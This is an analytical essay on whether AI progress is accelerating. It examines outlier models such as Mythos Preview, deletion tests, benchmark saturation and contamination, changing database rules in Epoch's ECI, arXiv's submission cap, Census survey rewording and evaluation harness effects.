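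Anthropic concluded that its progress had bent upward, but that AI had not doubled the pace of its research. Employees who worked on the advances said in interviews that AI had not helped significantly, though Anthropic keeps the details confidential. In a survey, technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic argues that even this would not double the pace of overall progress, because research also needs computing power. When the company investigated several early reports of major discoveries by the model, the discoveries turned out to be smaller than reported. Any help from AI in building Mythos Preview must also have come from earlier models. These arguments only concern the cause of the bend. Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the bend would last.

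METR's estimate is also too imprecise to show how much, if at all, Claude Mythos improved on Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports an estimated time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, so the interval allows anything from a decline to a gain of more than two doublings. METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

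### An outlier, a larger model or a new trend

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* leans towards the view that Mythos Preview was an outlier, but it may have been one only relative to Anthropic's earlier models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd reports that outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch's public index, in contrast with the AECI. Epoch's September table does not include Mythos Preview, but it shows that Anthropic had been behind. Opus 4.6 was 2.2 points below the trend for reasoning models across all companies, and Opus 4.7 was 3.9 points below. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, was 0.5 points above the trend. When a company catches up with its rivals, its own series rises sharply, while the industry's frontier may continue as before.

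The lead varied by field. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put the model about seven months ahead of trend on an index of cybersecurity skills. A series made up mostly of cybersecurity tasks would show a larger break than a general one.

Another explanation is that Mythos Preview was a bigger model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that it belongs to a new tier above Anthropic's Opus models. Opus 4.7 came out nine days later and was only 1.0 AECI points above the old line. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz infers from this that Mythos Preview was above trend because of its size.

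Opus 4.8 also followed the old trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports scores of 155.5 for Opus 4.8, 154.1 for Opus 4.7 and 158.3 for Mythos Preview on a reduced set of 11 evaluations. Opus 4.8 gained 1.4 points over Opus 4.7 in 42 days, and the old trend would have added 1.6. Although both Opus releases fit the old trend, neither changed the reported slope ratio of 1.86 to 4.3, because Anthropic calculates it from frontier models only and both scored below Mythos Preview.

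By the calculation above, two releases on the old line should be enough to rule out a level shift of nearly 6 points, unless the scatter is more than twice that of Epoch's reasoning models. But this applies only to models of the Opus class. If a larger model explains the jump, Opus models would never have shared it, and the better comparison is Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June in two versions (the other is Fable 5). An additive outlier, a larger tier and a new trend imply different results for that model, 63 days after Mythos Preview:

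| Reading | Expected AECI of a new flagship, relative to Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| Additive outlier, return to the old line | 3.5 points lower |
| Larger tier, then growth at the old rate of 13.6 a year | 2.3 points higher |
| New trend of 28.8 a year | 5.0 points higher |
| New trend of 67.4 a year | 11.6 points higher |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 calls it the most capable model the company has trained, which counts against a return to the old trend line. It also describes the model's AI research capabilities as "on the expected trendline", which makes the steepest new trend less likely. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 placed that model no higher overall than Fable 5. The introduction of a larger model tier, followed by growth at about the old rate, fits these releases best, although a moderate increase in the slope is hard to rule out with so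 few models.

If that is right, the jump was a real level shift, and Anthropic would need another increase in size to repeat it. Whether the company's growth has also sped up is a separate question.

### Deletion tests

A deletion test removes part of the data and repeats the analysis to see how much the conclusion depends on it. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI used one to compare eight trend shapes, from a straight line to a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. It first found the shape that best predicted the following six months of data. It then dropped each observation in turn and checked whether another shape would have won. Epoch added any shape that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials to the set of best-performing fits. It calls this an approximate technique, not a formal test.

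The 5% rule can miss a single decisive model when a series has more than 20 observations. Each deletion is then less than 5% of the trials, so one influential model is not enough to bring a rival shape into the set, even if the whole result depends on that model. In a series of 20 or fewer observations, one influential model is enough.

Epoch also prepared the data in other ways. One version was a daily series that carries the best score forward until a new record, from which Epoch dropped blocks of 10% of the days. GPT-4's plateau lasted 352 days, which is more than 10% of any period shorter than about nine and a half years, so no single block would remove it from a series that short. Another version is less affected by the plateau because it uses the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. Epoch reports that its broad conclusions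 held in all the versions.

To test for an outlier release, an analyst should delete the model from the original data, redraw the frontier and fit the trend again. For a joint break, the analyst has to remove the model from every series at once, because any series that keeps it still contains the suspected cause. In a combined index, the strictest version of the test also re-estimates all the other models' scores, because the deleted model may have linked old benchmarks to new ones.

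Deleting all of a developer's models tests whether the slopes depend on that developer, not just on one release. OpenAI set four of the ten non-reasoning records in Epoch's table and ten of the 13 reasoning records. The table below gives the slopes after each deletion, in ECI points a year. The single-model rows show the effect of removing only one point, while the last row also reflects redrawing both frontiers.

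| Deleted | Non-reasoning models | Reasoning models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.4 | 14.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 | 10.8 | 14.2 | 1.3 |
| Any other non-reasoning model | 5.8 to 6.4 | 14.2 | 2.2 to 2.4 |
| Any one reasoning model | 6.4 | 13.8 to 14.6 | 2.2 to 2.3 |
| All OpenAI models | 11.5 to 12.6 | 13.9 | 1.1 to 1.2 |

The range in the last row depends on whether the non-reasoning series starts with PaLM 2-L or LLaMA-65B. The slope for non-reasoning models depends on OpenAI, while the slope for reasoning models is nearly the same with or without it. But the last row is not a better estimate of the speed-up than the first. Other developers were catching up with GPT-4 in 2023, so removing OpenAI makes the non-reasoning slope a measure of how fast they caught up. Followers can improve faster than the leader because they know what is possible.

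Deleting Mythos Preview is less informative because no later model had advanced Anthropic's frontier when the company calculated its ratio. Without Mythos Preview, the series returns to the earlier trend whether the model was an outlier or the start of a new trend. A deletion test can show that a result depends on one model, but only later releases can show whether that model was exceptional.

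## Saturated and contaminated benchmarks

Faults in benchmarks, like an exceptional model, can move many series at once. Saturation makes scores level off while models keep improving, and contamination raises scores even when models haven't improved.

### How steady progress produces a flat line

Suppose capability rises by one unit a year, and a benchmark follows the logistic formula with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty equal to the starting capability. The yearly scores are then σ(0), σ(1), σ(2), σ(3) and σ(4), or 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The yearly gain shrinks from 23 percentage points to 15, 7 and then 3, even though capability rises at a constant rate.

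The slope of this curve is s(1 − s), where s is the score, so it falls from 0.25 at a score of 50% to 0.018 at about 98%. If a change of settings moves the score by 1 point, the implied capability moves by 0.04 units at 50% and by 0.57 units at about 98%, which is more than half a year of progress.

The equal yearly units depend on the assumed curve, as Lewis warns, but any score with a maximum must eventually flatten, whatever the curve's shape.

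### Joint slowdowns and joint recoveries

Benchmark designers usually aim for tasks just beyond the best models of the day, so benchmarks from the same period tend to be similarly difficult, and their scores tend to level off at about the same time. Harder benchmarks then replace them. In the invented example below, capability again rises by one unit a year, and the new benchmark is six units harder than the old one.

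| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old benchmark (%) | 50 | 73 | 88 | 95 | 98 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| New benchmark (%) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 12 | 27 | 50 | 73 | 88 |
| Average (%) | 25 | 37 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 63 | 75 | 87 | 94 |

An analyst who switches benchmarks in year 4 sees yearly gains jump from 3 points to 15 and then 23. Averaging the two benchmarks doesn't help much. The average gains 12 points in the first year, only 5 in years 3 and 4, when one benchmark is near its ceiling and the other near its floor, and 12 again in year 6. If ten old benchmarks and ten new ones had these difficulties, together they would show the same false slowdown and recovery.

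Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found high saturation in 29 of 60 text benchmarks. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error to get R, then calculated exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the top five models are indistinguishable. They classed values of at least 0.7 as high saturation. The share of highly saturated benchmarks was 42.9% among those less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant, so age is a weak guide to when a particular benchmark will flatten.

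The count of 29 depends on Akhtar and colleagues' choice to treat a benchmark of n questions as if it had only √n, which they made to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. For 500 questions and scores of 81% and 76%, this gives an index of 0.85, but counting all 500 questions gives 0.02. When they tried the full count, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their order barely changed. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it includes benchmarks on which the leading models have all stalled at similar low scores.

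### What a combined index can and cannot repair

A combined index such as the ECI corrects much of the distortion by converting scores back to a capability scale, on which 73%, 88% and 95% are again one unit apart.

The conversion is inaccurate when a benchmark's real ceiling is below 100%. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, contain errors, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. Leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. If the benchmark in the first example had a ceiling of 93.5%, its scores would be 47%, 68%, 82%, 89% and 92%. A formula that used the same difficulty and discrimination but assumed a ceiling of 100% would convert these to yearly gains of 0.90, 0.77, 0.56 and 0.32 units. Growth would seem to fall by almost two thirds, even after the correction for saturation. Refitting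 the benchmark's discrimination would reduce this error but not eliminate it.

An index also can't recover information that its scores no longer contain. If every score has an independent error of 1 point, one benchmark at 50% measures a model's ability as precisely as 200 benchmarks at 98%. If the only error is luck in the choice of questions, which matters less near the ceiling, it takes only 14 benchmarks at 98% to match it. When nearly all the tests in an index are saturated, its newest values depend on the two or three that aren't. Agreement between the index and one of those unsaturated tests is weak evidence, because the index mostly repeats that test's result.

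### METR's suite in 2026

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger task suite in January, noted that the latest models failed relatively few of the tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, described even the larger suite as "nearly saturated".

A time horizon has no upper limit, so when a task suite is saturated, the estimate becomes erratic instead of levelling off. Under a simplified formula, a model with a horizon of h hours completes a share h/(h + t) of tasks that take a person t hours. A model with a 64-hour horizon would therefore complete 80% of 16-hour tasks, and one with a 128-hour horizon would complete 89%. METR estimated that 19 tasks in its suite would take a person more than eight hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). If all 19 took 16 hours, doubling the horizon from 64 to 128 hours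 would add fewer than two successes, and a single lucky success would raise the estimate from 64 to 93 hours.

According to Cotra, who works at METR, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 tasks at least some of the time and four of them reliably. Its estimated horizon was 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it because a model that passes nearly every task may be slightly or vastly better than the tasks require. METR had also often guessed how long the longest tasks take humans instead of measuring it. Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally, but she raised her forecast for the end of 2026 from 24 hours to more than 100 because of the solved tasks and the large software projects that agents had completed elsewhere.

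METR's warning about estimates above 16 hours followed in May. Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are hard to make. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* estimates that timing humans on two of METR's task sets took several researcher-years. The commenter expects the difficulty to grow exponentially with task length while the results become less meaningful, partly because most jobs longer than 16 hours are not self-contained. Cotra similarly argues that a month-long project may not test anything that shorter tasks don't, because a team can split it into shorter pieces.

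In November, METR published an update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

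The old task suite's interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon includes 40 hours, so the suite couldn't have shown whether a model with a 40-hour horizon was an advance on Opus 4.6. The new suite can measure longer horizons, but timing people on such long tasks is difficult, and a shared error in the estimated durations would shift the measured horizons of all the strongest models together.

METR also added tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. These tasks are far from saturated, but a score of zero hides differences between models just as a perfect score does. A model that nearly designs a useful evaluation gets the same result as one that is nowhere close, so the first task will show no progress until a model succeeds.

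### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024, had a low ceiling and was contaminated. Each task comes from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model has to change the code to pass tests it can't see. In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI stopped reporting results.

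OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that many tasks are flawed. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. The most common flaw was that hidden tests required a detail the problem report never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and so rejected correct solutions.

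That is about 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass any of them, the real ceiling would be 83.6%, and a model at 80.9% would have almost reached it. On the logistic curve, the rise from 74.9% to 80.9% is 0.35 units of capability if the ceiling is 100%, and 1.25 units if it is 83.6%. Assuming a 100% ceiling could therefore miss more than two thirds of the progress and make it appear to slow down.

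But models did pass some of the faulty tasks, which is part of OpenAI's second reason, contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, its written reasoning included when the project had introduced a parameter that the hidden tests required but the problem report did not ask for. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 points of the model's score, slightly more than the leading models' entire six-month gain. Some of those points may not come from memory, since a model can sometimes guess what a test expects.

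OpenAI then tested models from three companies for contamination. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task and up to 15 turns to elicit them from GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Another model rated how much each answer revealed, and a further check of the worst cases made sure that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer itself. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the problem report for at least some tasks. OpenAI published examples but did not estimate how many points contamination had added. The experiment shows that the models had been exposed to some of the tasks in training, but not that most of the gains on the benchmark came from memorization. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

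OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That is 7.1 percentage points a month, compared with 1.0 on SWE-bench Verified, so a chart that switched from one to the other would show a sevenfold speed-up. Converting both rates to capability, with a discrimination of 1 and a ceiling of 100%, reduces the ratio to 5.6. Lowering the ceiling of SWE-bench Verified to 83.6% reduces it further, to 1.6. The older test's ceiling can therefore account for much of a sevenfold jump, but 1.6 is not an estimate of real acceleration, because the periods and the tasks differ.

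OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken and withdraws the company's recommendation of the benchmark. An automated review with human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and a panel of engineers found 249. The best model passes 80.3% of all tasks, so if 30% are broken, at least 10 points of its score come from broken tasks. Some of these have tests so lenient that an incomplete fix passes. Others have overly strict tests or leave out requirements, so a model can pass them only by guessing correctly or already knowing the answer.

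### How one leak lifts many scores

Contamination becomes a common-mode artifact when several benchmarks draw on the same public source, or when several companies train on the same copied text. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of the older SWE-bench, so a model trained on the 12 software projects they both draw on can gain on both. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic discusses possible contamination in SWE-bench and in two benchmarks outside coding: CharXiv Reasoning, which asks about charts from scientific papers, and MMMU-Pro, which combines images with questions from many academic subjects.

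A simple formula gives the effect on a score. If a share c of the questions has leaked, and a model answers leaked questions correctly with probability m instead of its usual s, its score becomes

s + c(m − s)

Suppose that 20% of the questions in three benchmarks have leaked and that the model gets 95% of those right. An analyst would infer the gain in capability from the logistic curve.

| Score without the leak | Score with the leak | Apparent gain in capability |
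|---|---|---|
| 30% | 43% | 0.57 units |
| 50% | 59% | 0.36 units |
| 70% | 75% | 0.25 units |

All three series jump together, but the apparent gain is more than twice as large on the hardest benchmark as on the easiest. A real improvement would have produced the same gain on all three, so the unequal gains distinguish this leak from real progress. If the leaked shares differed across benchmarks, however, the gains could happen to be equal.

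A single leak causes a level shift, because later models gain nothing further from it. It can also make later progress look slower, since improving at the underlying skill doesn't raise a model's score on questions it already remembers. Contamination would have to keep growing to raise the slope for years, for instance because each new training set contains more copies of the questions or more discussion of their answers.

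### Measuring contamination

The most direct check is to compare scores on a benchmark's original questions with scores on new or rewritten ones. A tester might change the numbers in a maths problem so that the remembered answer is wrong but the method is the same. In the example above, a model would score 59% on the originals and 50% on the rewritten set, and the 9-point gap would be the effect of the leak. Each set needs about 230 questions for a gap of this size to exceed the usual 95% margin of error, and many benchmarks have fewer.

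A gap can also arise because the rewritten questions are harder. If a model trained before the benchmark's publication does equally well on both sets, the rewriting probably hasn't changed the difficulty. If it shows the same 9-point gap, harder questions could explain the result without a leak.

Another method compares a model's scores on questions written before and after its training data cutoff. The model can't have memorised the later questions, so a contaminated model should score lower on them. Newer questions may also be harder, but that would lower every model's score from the same date, whereas a drop due to contamination should come later for models with later cutoffs.

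Private tests avoid contamination if they stay private. Testers have to send the questions to a model to get answers, which can expose them. When METR runs its private tasks on open-source models, it therefore requires the companies hosting the models to keep no data. Private tests still saturate. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, though only four of their 60 were private. This result is weak evidence about contamination, because a model can reach the ceiling of a private test by becoming good at it.

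### Telling saturation from contamination

Saturation hides progress and contamination invents it, so they move public benchmarks in opposite directions. Neither affects a private test that is still far from its ceiling. Comparing three kinds of test therefore separates them from a real change:

| Cause | Public tests near the ceiling | Public tests far from the ceiling | Private tests far from the ceiling |
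|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation during steady progress | Flatten | Keep to trend | Keep to trend |
| New contamination | Rise slightly | Rise above trend | Keep to trend |
| Real speed-up | Change little | Rise above trend | Rise above trend |
| Real slowdown | Flatten | Fall below trend | Fall below trend |

Tests in the first column can't distinguish steady progress from a real slowdown, and those in the second can't distinguish contamination from a real speed-up. Only tests in the last column can make both distinctions, and few tests belong there. METR's tasks belonged there until early 2026, when they were still mostly private but no longer far from the ceiling.

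The two faults can also cancel each other out. On SWE-bench Verified, faulty tests held scores down while memorized solutions pushed them up, and the published score shows only the net effect. Scores on a benchmark like this can stay close to their old trend while the models' real progress speeds up or slows down.

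## Changed rules for what a database counts

Even when every test works properly, someone has to decide which results a database counts. Changing that decision can shift every series drawn from the database.

Suppose that 40 models come out every year. Thirty cost $0.1 million each to train, and ten cost $5 million each. A database includes only models that set a benchmark record, and each year 12 of the cheaper models and four of the expensive ones do so. Its staff then add every model that cost more than $1 million. The yearly count rises from 16 to 22, the share of expensive models from 25% to 45%, and the average training cost from $1.3 million to $2.3 million. All three series break at the same time, although the mix of models that companies release hasn't changed.

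The date of the break depends on how the staff apply the rule. If they apply it only to new entries, the break appears in the year of the change, but if they apply it to all entries, the whole series shifts and has no break. Now suppose they adopt the rule in 2025 but know the training costs only of models from 2020 onwards. They then add expensive models from 2020 or later but no older ones. Because the chart plots models by release date, the break appears in 2020, five years before the rule changed.

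### Two vintages of the ECI

According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the standard ECI excludes models from before 2023 because their data are sparse, and models with fewer than four benchmark scores because their estimates are too uncertain. A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* called the pre-2023 exclusion understandable but probably a mistake.

Epoch AI relaxed both rules for its study of the 2024 break. It included models from as far back as December 2021 and accepted early models with only three scores. Every record-setting model had at least four, so only the date change affected the frontier directly. That change added four of the 17 records: Gopher (DeepMind), GLaM (Google), Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) and GPT-3.5 (OpenAI), with scores from 104.0 to 118.6.

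The table compares some scores from that study with those in Epoch AI's September 2026 data. Each dataset is a vintage, meaning the data as it stood on a given date.

| Model | ECI in the study | ECI in September 2026 | Change | Set a record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 84.89 | 90.72 | +5.83 | No |
| Llama 3-70B | 119.12 | 122.56 | +3.44 | No |
| GPT-4 | 125.80 | 126.19 | +0.39 | Yes |
| o3-pro | 148.75 | 147.51 | −1.24 | Yes |
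| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.99 | 153.06 | −0.93 | Yes |

The large revisions to Phi-1.5 and Llama 3-70B don't affect the frontier, because neither model ever held the record. Of the study's 13 records from 2023 onwards, 12 moved by 1.24 points or less.

The exception is Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The study lists it once, with a score of 132.3 and a date of May 2024, which made it a record. The newer data list two versions, one from May 2024 with 127.2 and one from September 2024 with 132.7. The study presumably combined the later version's scores with the earlier version's date. The May version set no record, and OpenAI's o1-mini had already scored higher when the September version came out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in June 2024 and scored 130.0, therefore replaces Gemini 1.5 Pro as a record. If the other scores and the break date of 8 April 2024 stay the same, this change raises the estimated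 speed-up from 1.85 times to 1.99 times.

Revisions to weak models' scores can still affect a series that starts early, because the records of 2021 and 2022 were low. Between the two vintages, Llama 2-13B rose from 103.4 to 105.6 and LLaMA-65B from 109.0 to 109.7. If Gopher and GLaM rose by similar amounts, the long frontier would start higher and its early slope would be a little lower.

New results also shift old scores, as Epoch AI notes, and the set of benchmarks has changed too, so the rules don't account for all these changes. When Epoch checked the effect of its relaxed rules, the ranking of models hardly moved. The largest change was Claude 3 Haiku's fall from 97th to 102nd. This check is only partly reassuring, because a slope depends on scores, not ranks. If every weak model rose by five points, the ranking could stay the same while the early slope fell.

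Epoch also has rules about the scores themselves. For example, it found errors in 43% of the problems in the first three tiers of FrontierMath's original version, so it rescales those scores to make 57% the maximum. A score of 40% becomes 70%, and a score of 10% becomes 18%. With a discrimination of 1, the higher-scoring model gains 1.3 units of capability and the lower-scoring one only 0.6, although refitting the benchmark's difficulty and discrimination would absorb some of the difference. Finding errors in an old test can therefore change the apparent gap between weak and strong models, even if no model is retested.

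The minimum number of scores also affects the newest part of the series. A model released in June that gets its fourth score in September enters the index in September, but the chart places it in June. Until September, the frontier may look flatter than it is. Epoch now counts only scores between 10% and 90% towards the minimum, which could lengthen the wait for very strong models because their results on saturated benchmarks no longer count.

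### How often companies release models

Even when a database's rules stay fixed, an analyst has to choose which releases to include in a trend. More frequent releases can then look like faster progress.

Suppose capability inside a company grows by one point a month, from 100. The company releases a model at the start, another after 12 months, and then one every three months. In month 6, the best public model still scores 100, although the company has reached 106. In month 18, the company releases a model that scores 118, matching its internal capability. Over that year, the best public score rises by 18 points, while the company's capability rises by 12. The extra 6 points come entirely from the shorter wait between releases, and they don't recur. From month 18 to month 30, both rise by 12.

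The frontier also tends to rise by chance when more models are released. If models are normally distributed around a trend, a single model lies on the trend on average, while the best of four lies about one standard deviation above it. With the 1.2-point scatter of the ECI's reasoning records, going from one release a quarter to four would raise the frontier once, by about 1.2 points, without changing its long-run slope.

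Records have become more frequent in the ECI. In the data from Epoch's first study, one model set a record in 2023, and six did in each of 2024 and 2025. A fit that gives each record equal weight therefore depends much more on 2024 and 2025 than on 2023.

For its 2026 report, Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways:

| Preparation | What it includes | What it helps to guard against | Remaining weakness |
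|---|---|---|---|
| State of the art on release | Each model that beat all earlier ones | Small or cheap models pulling the trend down | Busy periods get more weight |
| Named releases | Main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Minor variants, and selection of only the luckiest models | Companies decide which models get a new number |
| Daily maximum | The best score so far, for every day | Busy periods getting more weight | Long waits become plateaus |
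| Daily interpolation | A straight line between successive records | Frequent releases looking like faster progress | Sudden jumps look gradual |

In the example, daily interpolation gives 106 in month 6 and 118 in month 18, which matches the company's true path. It matches only because progress inside the company was steady. If the company had made all its progress in the last month before a release, the plateau would have been more accurate.

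For the first two preparations, Epoch also calculated forecast errors per release and per day, so that a burst of releases could not dominate the comparison. But all four preparations use the same underlying scores, so agreement between them does not rule out a mistake like the one with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Counts of notable models

Epoch also keeps a database of more than 3,500 AI models and marks some of them as notable, using criteria that have changed over time. Its *Epoch Database Guide*, last updated in February 2024, called a model notable if it improved the state of the art on a recognised benchmark, had more than 1,000 citations, mattered historically or had many users. By June 2026, according to its *Inclusion*, the citation threshold had risen to 5,000, and a model could also qualify through its training cost or at the discretion of Epoch's staff.

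Epoch AI had added the cost criterion by September 2025, when its *Data on AI Models* listed it. The date of the higher citation threshold is harder to find. Epoch AI's *Changelog* has entries for June 2024, May 2025 and July 2025, but none mentions the change, and the Epoch AI page that introduces the database still gives the threshold as 1,000 citations.

Both changes probably increase the share of models from recent years. Papers take years to collect citations, so a higher threshold mainly removes older models, while expensive training runs are mostly recent. Suppose the old criteria counted 40 models from 2016 and 30 from 2025. If 20 of the 2016 models had qualified only through 1,000 to 5,000 citations, and the cost criterion adds 25 models from 2025, the new counts are 20 and 55, and a 25% decline becomes 175% growth.

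The cost threshold can also rise. It is the greater of $1 million in 2023 dollars and 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far. Once the most expensive model costs more than $100 million, the threshold rises with that cost, which slows the growth of the count.

Epoch AI's *Database updates* explains that staff add entries almost daily, including older models they have only just identified as notable. In October 2023 they reviewed the whole database for notable models they had missed, and that autumn they planned to add 1,000 more systems. These additions would not appear as a jump in late 2023, because each model is counted in the year of its release. The latest months are always incomplete, because Epoch aims to add the most prominent models within days but others can take months. A count by release date therefore tends to show a slowdown at the end that later additions remove.

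### arXiv's limit on submissions

Counts of research papers can also reflect the rules of the site that publishes the papers. On 1 October 2026, arXiv, the largest server for papers that have not yet been peer reviewed, limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Monthly submissions had grown about 10% a year from September 2016 (9,869) to September 2024 (20,569), then about 40% a year to September 2026 (40,363).

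Submissions rose again after the limit took effect, to a record 42,152 in October, as Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports. That is 4.4% more than in September, but October has an extra day. Submissions per day rose by 1.1%, compared with an earlier average of 2.8% a month. The limit may have slowed growth slightly, but one month of data is too little to tell.

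The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting. If one member of a group used to submit six papers a month, three members can now submit two each. The total stays at six, but the number of active submitters triples and the number of papers per submitter falls by two thirds. An analyst who didn't know about the limit could conclude that many new researchers had arrived and that each was less productive.

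Unlike Epoch's revisions, this change is easy to date. arXiv counts papers by the month of submission, so any effect of the limit should begin in October 2026.

### A new survey question about AI use

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the clearest example. Until November 2025, it asked businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about AI use "in any business function" (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026).

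Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group reports that, under the old wording, the share of businesses using AI rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. The new wording immediately raised it to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes the jump to uses in marketing, administration, finance and other functions that the old question missed. From December 2025 to May 2026, the share stayed between 17% and 20%.

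The Census Bureau reworded its question about planned use at the same time. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% of businesses planned to use AI within six months, while more than 20% expected to use it in the first half of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Current and planned use both rose sharply, but their agreement does little to confirm a real surge because the same survey produced both figures and both questions had become broader.

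Adoption may still have accelerated earlier. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg used only answers to the old question and found that growth rose from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around August 2024. He describes the date as exploratory because he selected it using the data. At 4.4 points a year, the 7-point jump from the new wording equals about 19 months of growth.

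Joining the two series requires an assumption about how the new wording would have affected earlier answers. If the new question always adds 7 points, the share at the beginning of 2024 would have been 11.6%, and adoption grew by 47% between then and late 2025. If it always multiplies the share by 1.7, the earlier share would have been 7.8%, and adoption grew by 117%. A bridge run, in which comparable groups of businesses answer each version of the question over the same months, would help to choose between these assumptions by showing whether the gap stays at 7 points or grows with adoption.

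### Applying the old and new rules to the same period

When the raw data survive, an analyst can separate the effect of a rule change from that of other revisions by applying both rules to one vintage, then one rule to both vintages. The table does this for the ECI, using records up to November 2025 and two lines that meet on 8 April 2024. Slopes are in points per year.

| Data | Slope before the break | Slope after the break | Ratio |
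|---|---|---|---|
| Study's vintage, with models from before 2023 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.9 |
| Study's vintage, without them | 2.7 | 16.2 | 6.1 |
| September 2026 vintage, without them | 1.9 | 16.3 | 8.4 |

The date rule lowers the earlier slope by 5.7 points a year, and the revisions lower it by another 0.7. Epoch reports that leaving out the early models doesn't substantially change its conclusions. The speed-up appears in every row, but its size depends heavily on the rule.

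The ratios of 6.1 and 8.4 are not better estimates than 1.9. Without the early models, only GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus remain before the break, so the earlier slope mostly reflects GPT-4's long plateau. The ratio of 1.9, however, relies on very uncertain early scores, such as Megatron-Turing NLG's, whose interval runs from 94 to 127. A complete comparison would also re-estimate the whole index under each rule instead of just removing four models from the frontier.

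The comparison has to cover the same models as well as the same period, which matters for METR because it re-estimated only some of the older models when it changed its task suite. For counts, the analyst also needs to know when each entry was added and which criterion it met. Epoch's 2024 guide describes a field for the criterion, but the only automatic date it lists is the date of the last edit, which changes whenever someone corrects an entry. Old copies of the database show when an entry first appeared, and the guide describes a script that saves a copy on the first of every month.

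## Changed test software and task sets

A database's rules determine which scores it includes, but the scores depend on the test software and the tasks. Evaluators sometimes change these, and a single change can affect scores on many benchmarks.

### What a harness contains

To test a model, a harness sends it a prompt, gives it tools, runs its commands on a computer with limited memory and time, and grades the result. A change to any of these steps can alter the score.

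On simple question sets, the prompt now matters fairly little. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and randomness settings. The test has only 198 questions, so the differences could be due to chance. The scaffold, the part of the harness that lets a model work step by step with tools, matters more. Switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

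Scores also depend on which company runs the model. Several companies host open models, and Epoch AI found that some hosts cut answers short or returned errors, especially with newly released models. A new model's score can therefore be too low at first and rise once its hosts fix their bugs.

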